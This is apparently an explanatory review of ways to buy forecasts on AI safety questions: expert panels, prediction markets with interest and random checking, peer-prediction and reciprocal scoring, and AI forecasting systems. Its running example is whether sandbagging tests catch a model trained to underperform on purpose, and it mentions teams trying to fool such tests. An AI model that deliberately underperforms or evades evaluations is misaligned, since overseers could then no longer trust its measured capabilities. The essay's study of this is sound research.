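Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Hypermind's forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

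The experts may also have done better because they expected faster progress in general. That expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Experts and proven forecasters both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favors such rules. A sponsor should still calculate the trend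 before hiring a panel, then ask the panel for reasons to depart from it.

Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. A sponsor therefore can't choose between the estimates of 20% and 0.12% by checking which side has better predicted benchmarks and hydrogen prices.

### A panel without resolvable questions

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study shows the kind of estimates a sponsor can get from a panel when nobody can check the answers later. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous AI capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%.

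In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust. Experts were to use the most severe level that applied to any type of harm. Two experts could both say 20% while one imagined a pandemic and the other an expensive cyberattack, so no one could tell in 2030 which of them had been right, or pay them for accuracy.

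The figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the real chance should be lower, but the study doesn't show by how much. LEAP's experts seem to have been less worried. Their median answers imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The Delphi study's broader definition of harm may explain part of the difference.

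Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. That qualification is easily lost. For example, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) told readers there was a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", although the survey's definition didn't require any deaths.

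The study is more useful for deciding what to ask next. Even assuming practical safety measures, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they mostly held AI developers and governments responsible for dealing with them. A funder could commission questions about those five risks, using observable outcomes such as LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths.

### When to choose a panel over a market

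Who makes the forecasts seems to matter more than whether they do so in a panel or a market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets with polls that collect probabilities directly. Crowds of elite forecasters outperformed less select crowds by much more than either method outperformed the other. In DARPA's SCORE program, discussion groups also ranked research findings about as well as markets did.

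A panel is the better choice if the sponsor can name people who understand the subject and needs their reasons. It also works better for unlikely events. A panelist who thinks the chance of a power grid shutdown is 1% instead of 2% can say so, while a trader on the LMSR described earlier would have to tie up about $177,000 to move the price from 2% to 1%. A panel can also answer in confidence, which a company may need if the question is about a supplier's faulty safety test.

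A market is better than a panel if important news may arrive at unpredictable times, because it stays open between surveys. It can also reward someone who wouldn't have qualified for the panel, such as a student who has found a way to beat the test.

If the sponsor can pay someone to run the $2,000 sandbagging experiment, it should do that first and give the panel the result. Twelve superforecasters could then spend their three hours on what the result means for the developer's real models, at a total cost of about $4,000.

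## Questions that resolve late or never

A sponsor can pay a panel a flat fee to answer any question. But traders and panelists can earn a reward for accuracy only if somebody eventually finds out the answer, which may take decades. A sponsor with hundreds of similar questions may be able to check only a few. If the question is whether AI will cause human extinction, nobody could collect a reward for correctly answering yes.

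### The cost of waiting

Money invested at 5% a year grows by 63% in ten years. A trader who could earn 5% elsewhere won't buy a contract that resolves in ten years unless they expect it to pay at least 63% more than it costs. If a Yes contract costs 50 cents, the trader has to think the chance of yes is above 81%.

The same is true of No contracts, so a price can stay badly wrong even if everyone knows the right answer:

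| True chance of yes | Prices that nobody has a reason to correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% to 69% |
| 20% | 12% to 51% |
| 5% | 3% to 42% |

Suppose a question resolves in ten years and the true chance of Yes is 5%, but Yes trades at 40 cents. Someone who buys No at 60 cents can expect to have 95 cents when the question resolves, but the same 60 cents in a bond paying 5% a year would grow to 98 cents, so traders have little reason to correct the price. A company that buys a safety review whenever Yes trades above 25 cents would then buy one it didn't need.

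A bigger subsidy doesn't help, because each contract is still a worse investment than the bond. A trader could do better by selling early if other people soon moved the price in the trader's favor, but those people would have the same reason not to trade.

### Paying interest on stakes

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket in September 2025. By February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. Few long-term markets had resolved under these policies by then, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea in 400 simulated markets.

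Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. They bet on an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. Before betting, each trader privately saw 200 random draws with that chance. Traders could also put money into a safe investment paying 4% a year or a risky one paying 10% on average. The event resolved in either four days or two years, and half of the markets paid interest at the safe rate.

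| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between buy and sell offers | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

In the simulation, waiting two years added only 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Maresca had expected about six points, based on an earlier economic model. A study of the old exchange Intrade had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that much of the error in real long-term markets comes from a lack of information. The simulation kept information the same for both periods.

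The result is encouraging for exchanges, but it doesn't show that waiting hardly matters for a sponsor. The simulated traders got their information free, and each had 200 draws, enough to estimate the true chance to within about 1.5 points. Maresca also left out cautious traders, who had rarely taken part in trial runs. The finding about participation is probably more useful, because a question that attracts only a few traders can't work well without most of their money.

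A sponsor running its own market can pay interest cheaply, since it holds the stakes and can invest them in government bonds. The bonds would cover the roughly $5,980 in interest that the researcher who staked $9,508 on the sandbagging question would receive over ten years at 5%. The sponsor should pay interest on the original stake. Kalshi and Polymarket pay it on a position's current value, so a trader who spends $500 on contracts gets only half as much interest if the price halves the next day. Traders also need to believe that somebody will still be there to pay them in ten years, so it makes sense for an independent trustee to hold the money.

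### Checking a few questions at random

Suppose a sponsor wants forecasts on whether each of 100 sandbagging tests will catch a model trained to underperform. Checking one test costs $2,000, so checking all 100 would cost $200,000. The sponsor can instead collect forecasts on every test but check only five, drawn at random, for $10,000.

If the sponsor checks a share r of the questions, it has to multiply the payments by 1/r to give forecasters the same incentive to work. Here r is 5%, so a reward of up to $100 per question becomes a reward of up to $2,000 on each of the five questions checked. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and reports it still expects to earn $84 per question under the quadratic rule. The sponsor pays the same amount for forecasts on average and saves $190,000 on checks.

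Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that under a proper scoring rule, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly as long as there is some chance that their forecasts will be checked. Multiplying the payment therefore affects only how much effort they make. If the sponsor kept the maximum at $100, forecasters would expect about $4 a question and probably wouldn't do much research.

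The draw has to come after the forecasts, because otherwise people will work only on the five questions that count. Liu and colleagues worried about this in DARPA's SCORE program, where they expected other researchers to repeat only about 100 of the 3,000 studies with new experiments and another 150 with existing data.

In an LMSR, a sponsor can scale up the payments in two ways. It can cancel all trades on the questions it doesn't draw and multiply profits and losses on the others by 20. Or it can sell contracts at the usual prices that pay $20 instead of $1, but only if the question is drawn. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, proved that both give a trader the same expected profit. For a researcher who moves a price from 50% to 80% with b = $100, the results would be:

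| | Drawn, answer is yes | Drawn, answer is no | Not drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied profits and losses | $940 | −$1,833 | $0 |
| Contracts that pay $20 | $2,681 | −$92 | −$92 |

If 80% is right, the researcher expects to earn $19.27 either way. Most people would prefer to risk $92, but $20 contracts expose the sponsor to unlimited losses, because someone can keep buying them for up to $1 each, and each might pay $20. A sponsor that uses them should cap how many each person can buy.

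With multiplied profits and losses, the sponsor can lose at most $1,386 on each question it draws, or $6,931 on five, the same maximum as on 100 ordinary markets. This limit holds only if the sponsor always draws five questions. If it gave each question a separate 5% chance of being drawn, it could draw far more than five, and its possible loss would exceed $6,931.

### When prices decide what gets checked

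A sponsor might prefer to check the tests that traders consider most likely to fail, or to fund whichever of two projects has the higher price, rather than choose questions completely at random. A market whose prices influence such a choice is called a decision market, and traders have a reason to manipulate it.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert corrects A's price, the manager will still hire B and cancel all bets on A, so the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager will hire A, and the expert can profit from correcting A's price. The bets against B cost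 the expert nothing, because the manager cancels them.

The manager can solve this by choosing at random, with better odds for the favorite, and dividing each payment by the probability of the choice that was made. The manager might hire the favorite 95% of the time and the other developer 5%. With b = $100, the expert then earns an average of $2.16 by correcting A's price, whichever developer is the favorite. Pushing B's price down to 69%, which used to be profitable, now loses the expert an average of $3.07.

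Every option needs some chance of being chosen. If the manager would never hire A, the expert's payment can't depend on what the expert says about A, so the expert would lose no money by lying about A. Chen and colleagues proved that no payment rule can avoid this problem.

The chance can be small, but the payments grow as it shrinks. At 1%, the sponsor has to multiply them by 100, and the worst-case loss on a yes/no question with b = $100 rises from $69.31 to $6,931. The sponsor also has to carry out a choice traders think is bad whenever the draw selects it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding both problems by asking for forecasts of a proxy and then always choosing the option those forecasts favor.

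Decision markets therefore suit choices where a mistake does little harm, such as which claims to check. They are a very poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous AI model, because the developer would occasionally have to release one that traders expected to cause a disaster.

For the 100 sandbagging tests, the sponsor could use four of its five checks on the 20 tests whose prices are closest to its decision threshold and the fifth on one of the other 80. Each of the 20 tests would have a 20% chance of being checked and payments five times the usual size. Each of the other 80 would have a 1.25% chance and payments 80 times the usual size. The worst-case loss would still be $6,931.

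### Scoring people against each other

If nobody will ever check any of the answers, a sponsor can still compare them with one another. The simplest scheme pays two people if they give the same answer. Lehmann describes a game that used this scheme to label images cheaply, and explains that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The scheme therefore pays people to leave out the specialist knowledge a sponsor most wants.

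Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. Suppose two teams privately try to fool the same sandbagging test. The sponsor thinks there is a 70% chance that one team will find that the test fails if the other team does, and a 30% chance if the other team finds that it holds. The sponsor therefore treats a team's report of "fails" as a 70% forecast that the other team will report "fails", and a report of "holds" as a 30% forecast of the same thing. It then pays each team for its forecast under the quadratic rule.

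A team that has seen the test fail can expect these payments:

| | If the other team is honest | If the other team always says "holds" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "fails" | $79 | $51 |
| Reports "holds" | $63 | $91 |

A team earns the most by being honest, as long as the other team is honest too. But if both teams always say "holds" without running any experiment, each earns $91 instead of $79. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites experiments in which people settled on dishonest arrangements like this more often than on honest ones. In some newer designs, no dishonest arrangement pays more than honesty, though at least one pays the same.

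The sponsor also has to know the 70% and 30% figures in advance. Other versions need less information but assume a lot about the forecasters. For example, *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) assumes that everyone has the same estimate before seeing their own evidence. People who forecast AI risk don't, as the Forecasting Research Institute's study of skeptics and concerned experts showed.

### Surrogate scoring rules

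Sometimes a sponsor can't observe the true answer but has an unreliable substitute for it. Suppose a cheap automated check detects whether a sandbagging test fails but is wrong 20% of the time. Scoring forecasters directly against the check would push their answers towards 50%, because someone certain that a test fails would expect the check to report a failure only 80% of the time.

A surrogate scoring rule corrects for this. Let S(p, x) be the ordinary payment for forecast p when the answer is x, and let z be what the check says, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the check is wrong with probability e in both directions, the sponsor pays

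((1 − e) × S(p, z) − e × S(p, 1 − z)) / (1 − 2e).

A forecaster who says 80% would ordinarily get $96 for a yes and $36 for a no. With e = 20%, the surrogate rule pays $116 if the check says yes and $16 if it says no. If the true answer is yes, the check agrees 80% of the time, and the average payment is 0.8 × $116 + 0.2 × $16 = $96. If the true answer is no, the average is $36. Forecasters therefore earn what they would have earned if the sponsor had known the truth, on average. (A more general formula covers checks that are wrong more often in one direction.)

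The SCORE team had no such check, so it made a substitute from participants' forecasts. It estimated how often that substitute was wrong by comparing people's answers across many questions, then scored everyone with the formula. The team used these scores to award its monthly prizes, and Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after the prizes began. On a set of questions about art prices, where they knew the answers, the surrogate scores were close to the scores calculated from those answers.

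The method needs many similar questions, and Liu and Chen's version assumes that each person is about equally reliable on all of them. The sponsor must also know whether the true answer is more often yes or no.

More seriously, the method assumes that forecasters make mistakes independently. Suppose they have all read the same misleading paper claiming that a test works, and one of them has discovered that it fails. The substitute answer will almost certainly be that the test works. The surrogate rule would then pay that forecaster $16 for reporting an 80% chance of failure and about $126 for repeating the shared mistake by reporting 10%.

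### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduces a simpler method for questions that nobody can resolve. The sponsor recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't talk to each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get.

Suppose the second group's median is 25%. If the sponsor pays $100 × (1 − d²), where d is the distance between a forecast and that median, someone in the first group who said 30% gets $99.75 and someone who said 60% gets $87.75. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce good forecasts. If each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to give.

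Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too to win the prize. This is the reason for recruiting people with reputations to protect.

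Someone with private information also has to guess whether the other group has it. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups are likely to find the available information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article and shares it with their group, there is a 0.5% chance that the whole group misses it. This is a good answer for public information, but it doesn't help with a developer's employee who knows that a test is broken, because nobody in the other group could find that out.

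Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of June 2021. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, and another that they would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters' forecasts. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their main forecasts, and both beat the third. When people also had to say how uncertain they were, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes.

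This is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they respect, but it doesn't show that two groups can find the truth about something unknowable by predicting each other. The questions resolved within a month, participants could look up recent figures, and they were trying to match superforecasters who were competing to predict real outcomes. Lehmann notes that participants may have treated the superforecasters' answers as the truth.

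Reciprocal scoring can also answer questions about causes, which ordinary conditional forecasts often can't. A government is more likely to require masks when it expects many deaths, so forecasters might predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives. Karger and colleagues asked 24 accomplished forecasters to suppose that the United States adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and to predict each other's estimates of COVID-19 deaths. A sponsor could use the same method to ask how much a mandatory safety test would reduce harm from AI.

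Srinivasan and Karger (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapt the idea to a market. After each forecast there is some chance that the market closes. If it does, the sponsor pays nearly all of the forecasters according to how close they came to the last forecast, whose author had seen all the others. Suppose this market has b = $100, a researcher moves the price from 50% to 80%, and the last forecaster says 75%. The researcher earns

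$100 × (0.75 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.2/0.5)) = $12.34.

Nobody knows who will forecast last, so everyone has a reason to take the question seriously. Srinivasan and Karger prove that honesty is the best response if people expect others to be honest. A mistake shared by the group can still persist until the last forecast.

### A predicted share is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its LEAP panel to predict what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that each of several AI progress scenarios best matched what had happened. In November 2025 the institute announced the results as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, with a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

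Readers objected that these percentages weren't probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of it.

For example, suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. A panelist who expected the same voting pattern but predicted 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

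The institute replied that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred, and that a vote would let it score the forecasts. One of its researchers said that the criticism was useful but did not greatly affect the report's results. That is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. Still, the institute corrected the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

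The correction fixed the description but not the data. At least one superforecaster said they had misread the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress by mistake. The institute could have avoided most of the problem by asking for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer. The panelist in the example would have said 23%, because they expect the majority to be right in either case. The institute could still have scored that answer in 2030. It could also have asked for each panelist's own probability of rapid progress as a separate, unscored question.

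### Human extinction

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. If humanity survives, the quadratic rule pays $96 for saying 20% and $100 for saying zero. The honest answer would earn more than zero if humanity died out, but nobody would be there to pay or spend the money. A forecaster who cares only about the payment should therefore say zero, whatever they believe. Lehmann compares this to asking employees whether their company will go bankrupt and promising to pay them afterwards.

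Nobody would buy Yes in a market, for the same reason. Sellers wouldn't necessarily push the price to zero either, because they would forgo interest while they waited. At 5% interest, nobody would sell in a ten-year extinction market until the price rose above 39%, even if they were certain that humanity would survive. For a question about 2100, a stake would have to grow about 37-fold to match that interest. Paying interest on stakes would solve the sellers' problem but still give nobody a reason to buy.

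Paying in advance doesn't help much. If a skeptic gives a worried person $100 now, to be repaid with interest if humanity survives, that is just a loan. The worried person could borrow from a bank instead, which also couldn't collect after extinction, so they have no reason to offer the skeptic a better rate.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring on such questions because a sponsor can pay as soon as the forecasts are in. Some evidence suggests that such methods help with rare events. In one experiment Lehmann cites, people estimated low-probability events more accurately when they were scored against a combined forecast than when they were paid nothing for accuracy, and about as accurately as when they were scored with the Brier score. But after reviewing more than 25 methods for unverifiable questions, Lehmann concluded that the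 evidence was still too weak to recommend them for science, policy or business.

Under the squared-distance payment rule, a forecaster who says 0.12% when the other group's median is 3% loses only 8 cents of a $100 reward, even though the answer is 25 times too low. A sponsor should measure the distance in log-odds instead, so that such differences have a real effect on the payment.

No formula can correct for who is in the groups. Two groups like the skeptics in the institute's study might agree on 0.12%, two groups like the concerned experts might agree on 20%, and both pairs would earn nearly the full reward. A sponsor who wants to know about extinction should probably hire people from both camps for a flat fee and publish their estimates separately, with their reasons. The sponsor can then offer rewards for accuracy on events that would happen sooner and that the two camps disagree about.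 Tetlock also proposes having forecasters predict one another's judgments of which questions are most informative and which measures would reduce the risk most. Those answers may be more useful to a sponsor than another estimate of the risk.

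## Buying forecasts from AI systems

An AI forecaster doesn't need a reward for accuracy. It does the same work whether or not anyone ever learns the answer, so the sponsor only has to pay for the computing. But the sponsor has to judge the forecast by the system's record on other questions, which may be nothing like the sponsor's question.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that directs its research. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a simple version. The model writes five search queries, and the program retrieves the 20 closest matches from a collection of articles. The model rates their relevance, summarizes the best ones and makes five separate forecasts. The program reports the median.

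The instructions can be short. Metaculus tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before giving a probability. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.

More elaborate systems choose what to look up next. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which the model keeps a running record of its probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. After each search, the model updates the record, then searches again, opens a page or submits its forecast, with a limit of ten steps. The program repeats the process five times from scratch and averages the results.

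Murphy gives an example in which the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One of the five runs went like this:

| Step | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | No information yet |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | The US president had ordered the change, and Google Maps had adopted it |
| 3–9 | 65% | Further searches settled nothing |
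| 10 | 28% | The site uses fixed map images, which can take years to update |

WorldAtlas didn't display the name in time. The other four runs didn't account for the fixed images, and the five forecasts averaged 57%. Averaging protects a sponsor from one bad run, but here the other four outweighed the only good one, so it is worth reading the reasons from every run, as one would with a panel.

Repeated runs also show how much of an answer is noise. *The Corroboration Illusion* reports that a small model's probabilities differed by an average of 6 percentage points between two runs on the same questions. The company with an estimate of 20% and a threshold of 25% could buy the $500,000 review or skip it depending on which run it saw.

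### What one forecast costs

The price depends mainly on how much research the system does. *OracleProto* (2026) recorded 96,299 forecasting calls that cost $949.50 at October 2026 prices, or about a cent each, not counting search. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that older models with web search cost at most 30 cents for a batch of about seven questions. A stronger model and more reading raise the price to a few dollars. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid $5.85 per forecast for GPT-5.5 to search a news archive, or $3.90 if it could consult notes from its earlier forecasts on the same question.

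Commercial forecasts cost slightly more. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8 in credits. The system gave a probability of 7%, compared with 8.8% from a rival system by Preseen and 5–10% from a human superforecaster.

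At the rates LEAP pays its panelists, the $8 price of an AI forecast buys about nine minutes of a superforecaster's time or two minutes of an expert's. Twelve superforecasters working for three hours cost about as much as 250 AI forecasts. A sponsor could therefore update an AI forecast every month for under $100 a year, while a human panel's forecasts go out of date. Ye and colleagues found that forecasts improved most over periods when a lot of new evidence appeared, so it makes more sense to rerun the system after important news than on a fixed schedule.

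Paying for search seems worthwhile, since search improved the accuracy of all 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested. Spending more beyond that may not improve accuracy much. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament and found only a weak link between cost per question and accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

An AI forecaster can't find unpublished results. If research teams have tried to fool the sandbagging test but haven't published their results, the sponsor has to get those results and give them to the system.

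### AI against superforecasters

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from series of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

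so that higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model tested, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no significant difference overall between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On 11 August, Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

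Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Thirty-nine people made those forecasts, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots finished 20.03 points per question behind the professionals. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, neither of which was statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that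 four did in the summer.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench supplies a recent market price with each market question, and the superforecasters saw these prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined whether forecasters add anything to the price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of entries tested, none scored significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

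The headline result is slightly unfair to the forecasters because the analysis compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they received was ten days older and less accurate. Anyone who submitted the older price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the index. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

Murphy's system, which also saw the price, did slightly better than the market on 200 questions, but the difference could have been chance.

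As some evidence on the other side, Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is compatible with the ForecastBench results, because a trader can pick the few markets that look mispriced, while a ForecastBench entrant has to answer every question. About half of those questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to correct.

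The sandbagging question has no market price for a model to copy. ForecastBench ran its own models on market questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. A sponsor who bought one of these models because it scored 68.1 would be paying mostly for information that the market had supplied.

These models had no search tools, so a commercial system should do better than 51.5. Ye and colleagues give some idea of how much better. They tested models on 230 Polymarket events without showing them any prices. Many events had several possible outcomes, and the Brier scores add up the squared errors for all of them, so they run higher than usual:

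| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.771 |
| Best model without search | 0.650 |
| Best model with search and its earlier notes | 0.546 |
| Market price | 0.498 |

With search and notes, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed about 82% of the gap between uninformed guessing and the market's accuracy, which is impressive given that it had no market price to copy. But Ye and colleagues chose events with active markets and removed those that their news archive covered poorly, so a typical AI safety question would have been excluded on both counts.

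For an untraded question, the relevant scores are a system's results on other questions without a market, preferably ones with little news coverage. ForecastBench's dataset questions partly meet this standard, and AI systems do very well on them, with 17 ranking above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July. But a system can answer many of these questions by calculating from years of past data, which don't exist for questions such as whether sandbagging tests fail.

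### Forecasts of obscure research claims

Replication questions are again a closer match to AI safety questions. DARPA's SCORE program, which collected human forecasts of replications, also paid for three AI systems to assess research claims. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, all three failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Their designers had few replication results to work with, so they built the systems to predict experts' judgments, and the systems may have learned what experts find convincing rather than what replicates.

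The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds, starting in 2025. It gave teams the results of earlier replications and asked them to predict new ones.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth, minus that of the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

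The second round shows that AI forecasts of obscure claims can be useful. About 78% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. However, these figures count only each team's best model, chosen after the results were known, and a sponsor has to choose a model beforehand. The *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median AUC of 0.66 across all the models in round two. SCORE's human forecasters reached 0.76, but on a different and much smaller set of papers.

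Round three moved to studies of health behavior, where 46% of claims replicated, down from 55% in round two. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams expected too many claims to replicate because they had learned from the earlier rounds, though it cautions that 41 claims is a small sample. AI safety has far fewer resolved questions to learn from than social science, so calibration will probably be at least as difficult there.

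### Markets that mix people and programs

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets for 30 claims in which 97 researchers took part alongside trading programs. The markets ran in April 2023, and the programs were much simpler than today's language models. Each program represented one of 402 past replications and bought contracts when a new paper resembled that study on measures such as its statistics and authors. An LMSR set the prices. People had $25 to bet on each claim, and each program had $500.

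One hope for markets that include both people and programs is that each will keep the other trading. In *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023), programs made no trades in five markets when left alone, but started trading in four of them once people joined.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the programs alone. That is true of the average error in four of the six fields they tested, but scores calculated from their published prices are less encouraging:

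| | Programs only | Mixed | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all 30 claims | 17 | 16 | Not tested |
| Brier score, all 30 claims | 0.249 | 0.246 | Not tested |
| Correct predictions, 15 claims | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Brier score, same 15 claims | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

The programs on their own predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. The Brier scores are all close to 0.25, and 30 claims are too few to show which kind of market is best. A market with modern language models might do much better, but these results give a sponsor no reason to pay for the extra complexity.

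### Dividing a budget among many questions

A sponsor with many questions also has to decide how much to spend on liquidity, research and resolving disputes. *The Market Is the Reward*, published in November 2026, studies this choice in a simulation. The sponsor has a budget of 400 units and can list up to 60 contracts on whether particular datasets will be released within 12 days. For each contract it lists, it pays for an LMSR's worst-case loss, a monitor that looks for evidence and a reviewer who settles the outcome. The more it spends on each contract, the fewer it can list.

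Liquidity was the first thing worth fixing, but perfecting it added nothing once everything else was perfect. Better information helped most when it came last, raising the overall score by 0.33.

How the sponsor paid for evidence also mattered. When the monitor earned a fee for every report, it flooded the record with repeats of old news. The reviewer wasted effort on them, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts per simulation rose from 0.80 to 2.22. The researchers acknowledge that this increase follows largely from how they built the simulation. When they had Claude models read the news, the repeats barely affected forecast accuracy, so the harm came from the burden on the reviewer.

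The researchers chose every setting themselves, so a sponsor can't use the figures to decide how to split a real budget. The advice to pay only for new evidence still seems sound, because producing another report that repeats the last one is almost free with AI.

### When forecasters share a model

A sponsor can easily buy a hundred AI forecasts that repeat each other. *The Market Is the Reward* argues that agreement among copies of one AI agent should count as a single source. If the errors of five runs of the same model have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging the runs reduces the error variance by only 16% compared with a single run. If five forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces the variance by 56%.

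Forecasts from different companies may be less independent than they look, because the companies can build on the same language model and their systems can read the same websites. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He wasn't persuaded, partly because he thought the question was unlike those that AI forecasters have proved good at. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his views. A sponsor can avoid this by deciding, before seeing any answers, which questions it will trust AI on.

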